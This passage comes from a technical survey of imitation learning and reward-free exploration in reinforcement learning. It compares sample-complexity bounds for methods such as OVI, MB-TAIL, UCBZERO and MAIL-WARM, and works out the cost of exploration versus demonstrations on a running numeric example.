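where ξ is the error in each policy search, |ℛ| is the number of candidate rewards and n is the number of rounds. More computation reduces the last two terms but not the first. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues call a policy class approximately complete if κ stays below some constant as H grows, so that the first term grows only in proportion to H. With rewards of at most 1 per step, though, no policy can fall short by more than H, so the bound is informative only if κ is well below 1. Checking this beforehand is difficult, because κ covers every policy and every candidate reward.

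In the same paper, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also recommend starting the learner from states that the best policy within its abilities would visit. For example, a robot that can't jump high enough to dunk gains nothing from starting next to the rim, and would do better to practise a layup. Nobody knows the best achievable policy in advance, but older data from similar robots may cover much of its path, even if those robots performed badly. In their simulated maze and walking tasks, such data helped more when it better covered what the learner could do.

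### Learning what the expert values instead of what it does

Expert queries can also help an apprentice whose policy class is too small. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) consider experts whose behaviour is needlessly complicated. For example, a courier might choose which way to walk around a pond by some elaborate habit, even though both ways earn the same reward. A clone has to learn the habit, but the values of the two choices are much simpler to describe because they are equal.

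The OVI algorithm relies on an identity for the apprentice's shortfall. At each step, the identity compares the value of the expert's action with the value of the apprentice's in the states the apprentice reaches, assuming that the expert takes over afterwards. The sum of these differences over all steps is the total shortfall. The learner doesn't know the expert's value function, but it has a class of candidates that includes the true one, so it can guard against the candidate that makes its shortfall largest.

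OVI learns a policy one step at a time, starting with step 1. The policies for earlier steps determine the distribution of states at the next step. The learner runs these policies, asks the expert what it would do in the states they lead to, and searches for a policy that does nearly as well as the expert under every candidate value function. The learner doesn't need to explore because it only has to know about states that its own policy reaches.

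Viano and colleagues prove that demonstrations alone cannot achieve this. Without stronger assumptions, any method that uses only a fixed dataset needs more demonstrations as the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy class grows. An apprentice that goes right where the courier went left has not made a mistake, but the demonstrations may not cover its new path. With queries, it can ask the expert which way to go from there.

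This doesn't contradict Foster and colleagues, who assume that the learner can represent the expert's policy. OVI's bound on the number of expert queries is also still large. With rewards of up to 1 per step, it is H⁹/ε⁴ multiplied by the logarithms of the number of actions and the number of candidate value functions. In the running example, H⁹/ε⁴ alone is about 5 quadrillion. The experiments of Viano and colleagues are more encouraging. They gave each method either ten expert trajectories or ten rounds of queries, and shrank the apprentice's neural network relative to the expert's. OVI outperformed cloning, DAgger and a method that learns values from demonstrations alone, and its lead was largest when the apprentice's network was much smaller than the expert's.

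### Using old data to shorten exploration

Demonstrations can also reduce exploration without replacing it. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) studies a learner that observes rewards as it acts and has N demonstrations from a nearly optimal expert. The learner first trains a clone of the expert, adding one imaginary observation of every action in every state so that no action has probability zero. It then runs reinforcement learning with a penalty equal to λ times a measure of how much the new policy's action probabilities differ from the clone's.

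The penalty can be large if the clone is good. The expert itself differs from the clone by at most about SAH/N, so keeping close to the clone costs the learner at most about λSAH/N compared with the expert. Setting λ to εN/(SAH) keeps this cost near ε. The paper's algorithm solves the penalised problem in about H⁵S²A/(λε) episodes, which then comes to

H⁶S³A² / (ε²N).

Ten times as many demonstrations therefore reduce the exploration to a tenth. In the tabular case, however, learning for a single known reward takes about H³SA/ε² episodes without any demonstrations, so this bound is smaller only when the number of demonstrations N exceeds H³S²A, or 16 million in the running example. With a deterministic expert, cloning needs only 80,000 demonstrations for ε = 0.1. The theorem improves on both alternatives only when ε is below about 1/(HSA), or 0.0005 in the example.

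The data do not have to come from an expert. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning*, start with any set of recorded trajectories and let the learner explore to fill the gaps. Their algorithm has three stages:

1. Estimate how often the recorded data and each possible policy visit every state and action.
2. Explore with two policies, one that imitates the recorded data and one that goes where those data are thin.
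3. Combine all the data and, once someone supplies the reward, plan pessimistically.

The number of exploration episodes needed can be roughly proportional to σ, the share of the best policy's visits that the recorded data don't cover adequately. If a delivery company's records cover all but the last 5% of the best route, the learner may need only about a twentieth of the exploration it would need without them.

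This comes close to a two-stage method that uses demonstrations, since the learner doesn't see the reward until it has finished exploring. But σ depends on which policy turns out to be best. With demonstrations of the meadow path, σ is close to zero for the expert's own reward but close to 1 for a candidate reward with all its value on the treasure. A learner that must handle both rewards can't rely on the demonstrations to reduce how much it has to explore.

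### Which methods also recover a reward?

Most of these methods guarantee only a policy, even when they use rewards along the way.

| Method | Expert data | Access to the environment | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Demonstrations | None | Policy |
| DAgger and OVI | Answers in visited states | Episodes | Policy |
| Abbeel and Ng (2005) | Demonstrations | Episodes, known reward | Policy |
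| MMDP and GUITAR | Demonstrations | Restarts from recorded states | Policy |
| *Demonstration-Regularized RL* | Demonstrations | Episodes with rewards | Policy |
| *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* | None needed, any recorded data | Episodes, reward supplied later | Policy |

MMDP and GUITAR use rewards adversarially, as MB-TAIL does. Their guarantees don't ensure that any of these rewards describes what the expert wants well, and MMDP may choose a different one for each step. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* includes a version that estimates a reward from people's preferences between pairs of the cloned policy's trajectories. That reward could in principle be used elsewhere, but the comparisons contain little information about states the cloned policy seldom visits, and the theorem covers only the final policy.

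Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do prove a guarantee for the reward itself. They assume that it is a weighted sum of known features and add a bonus for randomising, so that each reward has exactly one optimal policy. The learner then looks for the weights that minimise

(best achievable value, including the bonus) − (average reward along the demonstrations).

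With n demonstrations, the squared error in the weights shrinks as 1/n. The difference between the learned policy's trajectories and the expert's shrinks at the same rate, which matches cloning and improves on the 1/√n of earlier results for inverse reinforcement learning. But the error measure gives little weight to changes in the reward that barely affect behaviour in the current environment, so the learned reward can still lead to a poor policy after the environment changes, as with the hiker's landslide.

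Like CATY-IRL, this method needs a transition model to calculate the best achievable value for a candidate reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour analyse the number of demonstrations but treat this value as known. A learner without a simulator would have to explore to estimate it, and their guarantee does not cover the error in that estimate.

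## When is one exploration phase worth its cost?

Behavioural cloning uses more demonstrations than MB-TAIL but no exploration, so the cheaper method depends on the price of a demonstration and the price of an episode. Take a problem with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, and allow an error of ε = 0.5, which is 5% of the highest possible total reward. Without constants and logarithms, the bounds give these figures:

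| Data | Rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration for all rewards | H³S²A/ε² episodes | 8 million |
| Exploration for one known reward | H³SA/ε² episodes | 400,000 |
| Demonstrations for MB-TAIL | H^(3/2)S/ε trajectories | 1,265 |
| Demonstrations for cloning | H²S/ε trajectories | 4,000 |

Ménard and colleagues proved the two exploration rates, and Xu and colleagues list the two rates for demonstrations. Exploring first saves 2,735 demonstrations and takes 8 million episodes, so each demonstration saved costs about 2,900 episodes. Dividing the rates gives a general price of

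HSA / (ε · (1 − 1/√H))

episodes per demonstration. It doubles when the number of states doubles or the allowed error halves, so the trade gets worse as the problem gets larger or the target stricter.

### When are 2,900 episodes cheaper than a demonstration?

If a surgeon's demonstration costs 100 dollars, exploration saves money as long as an episode costs less than about 3.4 cents. A simulated episode can easily cost less than that. But if the simulator can start from any state, the learner has a generative model and no exploration problem. Exploration therefore suits software that is cheap to run but can only start from the beginning, such as a game without save points.

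If each episode lasts one minute, a physical robot would need about 15 years to run 8 million episodes, while an expert could give the 2,735 extra demonstrations in 46 hours. A hundred robots exploring in parallel would still need eight weeks.

Exploration sometimes doesn't reduce the number of demonstrations needed. If the expert follows the same rule at every step, cloning needs only about 400 trajectories under Foster and colleagues' analysis, fewer than MB-TAIL's 1,265. If the aim is to test rewards instead of imitating the expert, the amount of exploration required is irrelevant to the choice, because no number of demonstrations can show what untried actions would have earned.

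### How far are the rates from real episode counts?

The figures show how the amount of exploration needed grows, but they aren't reliable estimates of the actual amount. That can be higher because the figures omit constants, or much lower if the environment is easy.

The experiments in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* show how much an easy environment can reduce the number of episodes a learner needs. They used random environments with 10 states, 5 actions and 6 steps, and counted the episodes needed for the average error on the worst of several rewards to fall to 0.1. The rate H³SA/ε² alone gives about 1.1 million episodes, but the paper's algorithm needed about 1,240 for 4 rewards and 3,153 for 128. Every action could lead to every state, which made these environments easy to explore, and a low average error is a weaker requirement than success with high probability.

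Differences between the rates can also shrink or disappear. In a test with 16 rewards, the paper's algorithm had the lowest error at seven of nine episode budgets. Jin and colleagues' algorithm did better at the other two, although it is designed to work for every reward and has a much larger bound.

### Sharing the exploration among experts

The price of 2,900 episodes assumes that the learner imitates one expert and then throws the model away. Uniform policy evaluation covers every policy and reward, so the same model also serves the next expert in the same environment. According to the rates of Xu and colleagues, a further expert adds 1,265 demonstrations and 8,000 episodes in which the learner runs the clone. For k experts, each demonstration saved therefore costs about

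2,900/k + 3

episodes. That is about 300 episodes with ten experts and 32 with a hundred. A factory that wants its robots to learn a hundred tasks from different workers might find exploration worthwhile even though it would be absurd for a single task.

If exploration fails, which the guarantee allows with probability δ, every apprentice plans with the same faulty model. A hundred separately trained clones would not all fail for the same reason.

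A later expert may also require more accuracy than the first. Halving ε takes four times as many episodes in total. In RF-UCRL, the algorithm of Kaufmann and colleagues, ε affects when the learner stops but not which actions it tries, so the learner can resume where it left off and count the episodes it already has as the first quarter of the new total.

### How many rewards make it worthwhile?

An engineer who already has N rewards could explore separately for each, which takes N · H³SA/ε² episodes. Exploring once for all rewards takes H³S²A/ε². The two are equal when N = S, which is 20 rewards in the example. Allowing for a failure probability of 0.01 lowers this number to about four, as in the comparison for CATY-IRL.

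But separate runs are wasteful, because transitions recorded for one reward are also informative about the others. Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that for a list of N rewards fixed in advance, the number of episodes needs to grow only with log N. Their algorithm, UCBZERO, works in two phases:

1. While exploring, the learner keeps a running estimate, for each state, action and step, of the exploration bonuses still ahead. It always takes the action with the highest estimate.
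2. Once it has the rewards, it replays the recorded episodes for each one and updates that reward's action values by Q-learning, a standard method that needs no transition model.

The proof shows that the error in the action values for each reward is never larger than the corresponding estimate from the first phase, so the errors for all N rewards must shrink as the estimates do. For this bound to hold for all N rewards together with probability 1 − δ, it may fail for each one with probability at most δ/N, so the bonus contains log(N/δ). For a learner that must handle every possible reward, the extra factor of S replaces log N.

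UCBZERO needs about H⁵SA · log N/ε² episodes. In the example, that is 40 million times log N, which is more than RF-Express needs for all rewards. Because of the H⁵ factor, the shorter list of rewards saves episodes only when S is larger than H² · log N.

Later methods reduced the main term to H³SA · log N/ε², but their lower-order terms are large here. Li and colleagues' algorithm has a lower-order term of H⁶S⁴A⁴/ε, or 200 trillion episodes. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* reduces this to H⁴S²A/ε, or 40 million. That is still Hε times the number of episodes needed to explore for all rewards, so this method is also worthwhile only when ε is small. With ε = 0.01 and 20 rewards, it takes about 9 billion episodes, while exploring for all rewards takes 20 billion.

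The lower-order term disappears if the learner can see the list while it explores. The algorithm in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* works in phases:

1. The learner keeps one transition model for all rewards. Before each episode, it computes an optimistic value and a policy for every reward, then draws one reward at random and follows its policy.
2. At the end of the phase, it runs each policy it has followed eight more times. From these new episodes, it computes a cautious value for every policy from step 1 under that policy's own reward.
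3. It multiplies the probability of drawing each reward by exp(gap/H), where the gap is the difference between the optimistic and the cautious value.

A large gap means that the learner still knows little about how to earn that reward, so the next phase runs more episodes for it. A reward that the learner has already mastered gets few episodes of its own, but the shared model still improves the estimates for that reward.

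| Rewards | Method | Episodes in the example |
|---|---|---|
| N known rewards | Separate runs | 400,000 × N |
| N rewards, visible while exploring | *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* | 400,000 × log N |
| N rewards, hidden while exploring | UCBZERO | 40 million × log N |
| N rewards, hidden while exploring | *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* | 40 million × log N |
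| All rewards | RF-Express | 8 million |

For 20 visible rewards, the learner needs 1.2 million episodes instead of 8 million, and for a thousand it needs 2.8 million. The break-even point moves from N = S to log N = S, which is about 485 million rewards in the example. The paper proves that for long lists the factor log N is unavoidable until log N reaches S. But its own bound omits the fourth power of a logarithm, which is about 31,000 for 20 rewards and δ = 0.01, so the real break-even point could be very different.

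An engineer who already has a complete list of rewards should therefore give it to the learner before exploration starts. Someone learning from an expert usually has no such list, because the candidate rewards in a matching loop depend on the data. MB-TAIL also needs uniform policy evaluation, which the guarantees for fixed lists don't provide.

Exploring for all rewards also assumes that someone eventually supplies each reward function exactly. This can fail in an online shop, where the reward for showing a product may be known only from whether customers clicked on it. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the learner sees only such noisy rewards on its recorded transitions, the number of episodes it needs must keep growing with log N, where N is the number of objectives. With enough objectives, the noise will make a bad action look good for at least one of them, however accurate the transition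 model is.

### Why demonstrations fall short against an opponent

For a single apprentice, enough extra demonstrations can replace exploration, but in a game against an opponent they may not, however many there are. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which two players act at the same time and one player's gain is the other's loss. The experts play a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing its policy alone. The learner has to find a pair with a small Nash gap, which is the sum of what each player could gain by switching alone to its best reply.

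The problem appears in a game with only three states. Player 2 chooses between a state where nobody earns anything and an arena where the two play a version of matching pennies that favours player 1. An expert player 1 would win in the arena, so an expert player 2 never goes there. The demonstrations therefore never show how player 1 should play there. A clone of player 1 has to guess, and an opponent who notices this can enter the arena and exploit the clone.

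The same difficulty arises in chess. Masters avoid openings that other masters can refute, so someone who has only memorised their games may lose to a bad opening. An apprentice that acts alone and copies its expert perfectly stays in states the expert visits, but in a game an opponent can force it into others.

Freihaut and colleagues prove that in such games, the Nash gap can stay at (H − 1)/60 or more no matter how many demonstrations the learner has. If the demonstrations contain the arena, but only rarely, the learner needs at least on the order of C/ε² demonstrations. C is the largest ratio, over states, of how often an opponent trying to exploit some policy would reach the state to how often the demonstrations reach it.

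Their algorithm, MAIL-WARM, solves the problem with a reward-free warm-up:

1. Let the expert play as player 2. From player 1's point of view, the game is now an ordinary environment with unknown transitions.
2. Explore this environment with the method of Jin and colleagues, which learns policies for reaching every state at every step.
3. Run these policies as player 1 for many further episodes, and record what the expert does as player 2.
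4. Clone player 2 from these records. Then swap the roles and do the same for player 1.

The learner doesn't know the reward, so it cannot work out how an opponent would exploit its clone. With reward-free exploration, it doesn't need to. No opponent of the expert can reach a significant state and take a given action there more than 2SAH times as often as the recorded episodes do. A clone that is accurate on the recorded episodes is therefore also accurate in the states an opponent might lead it to. This method uses the exploration data as a training set for cloning, which needs no transition model.

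The expert has to be available throughout, which is a much stronger requirement than having a set of demonstrations. Saving its answers wouldn't help much, because equilibrium play often requires randomising, and one answer does not reveal the probabilities. The bound is H⁷S³A³/ε² expert answers when both players have A actions, or 40 trillion in the example. This excludes the warm-up, in which the expert also has to play. The theorem requires about S³A²H⁶/ε warm-up episodes for each state and step, or 80 trillion in total.

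Cloning from ordinary demonstrations has a bound of H⁴SAC²/ε², which in this example is smaller than the bound with an exploration phase as long as C is below about 3,000. The exploration phase is most worthwhile when C is infinite, because cloning cannot work then.

Freihaut and colleagues tested the methods in a two-player race on a 3 by 3 grid, a game with 72 states. The clone's Nash gap stopped improving as the number of demonstrations grew, while MAIL-WARM's kept shrinking. MAIL-WARM also needed far fewer expert answers than MURMAIL, an earlier interactive method.

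Cloning works better in some games. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) proves that a clone can come close to an equilibrium if the expert's strategy is dominant, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does. For games with linear features, *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) replaces C with a feature-based ratio that is never larger than C. A demonstration in one state can then help in similar states that the experts avoided.

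### Costs that an episode count leaves out

An agent driving on a real road lacks the freedom to make mistakes that Ménard and colleagues describe in pure exploration. The 8 million episodes in the example contain 80 million transitions. Spread evenly, that is 80,000 attempts at each action in each state at each step, including the action that drives the car off a bridge. A reward-free learner has no reason to stop after the first crash, because it has to estimate how often that action leads to one.

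An engineer can forbid actions known to be dangerous. The guarantees then apply to the environment without those actions, which is enough for an apprentice if the expert never uses them. Someone trying to infer rewards loses more, because the data no longer show what the expert was avoiding.

Reuse also requires the environment to stay the same. Suppose a policy earns 1 at each of the ten steps, and wear later gives the machine a 1% chance of breaking down after every step, with no reward for the rest of the episode. The policy's value falls by 0.44. A model learned before the change doesn't include this drop, and the resulting error uses up nearly all of the 0.5 allowance. Demonstrations go out of date too, but collecting 4,000 new ones is usually easier than running 8 million new episodes. If the environment changes every year, an exploration phase may never be reused for enough experts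 to justify running it.

In a problem this small, matching one expert means solving about 40,000 planning problems with roughly 20,000 multiplications each, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. Long lists of rewards take more computing time. The algorithm in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* plans for every reward before every episode, so its computing time grows at least in proportion to N, although its number of episodes grows only with log N.

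Exploring first can happen before anyone knows what the data are for, an advantage that the episode count also doesn't measure. Li and colleagues give the example of recommendation systems, where user feedback may arrive long after the recommendation. In robotics, a laboratory could let its robots explore at night for months and invite an expert only when the model is ready. Neither an interleaved method nor expert-directed exploration can start that early.

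MB-TAIL can't do all its exploring in advance, however, because it has to run the clone after the demonstrations arrive. If the environment is no longer available by then, the learner has to estimate the expert's visits by plain counting. This takes H²S/ε², or 8,000 demonstrations, twice as many as cloning needs with no exploration.
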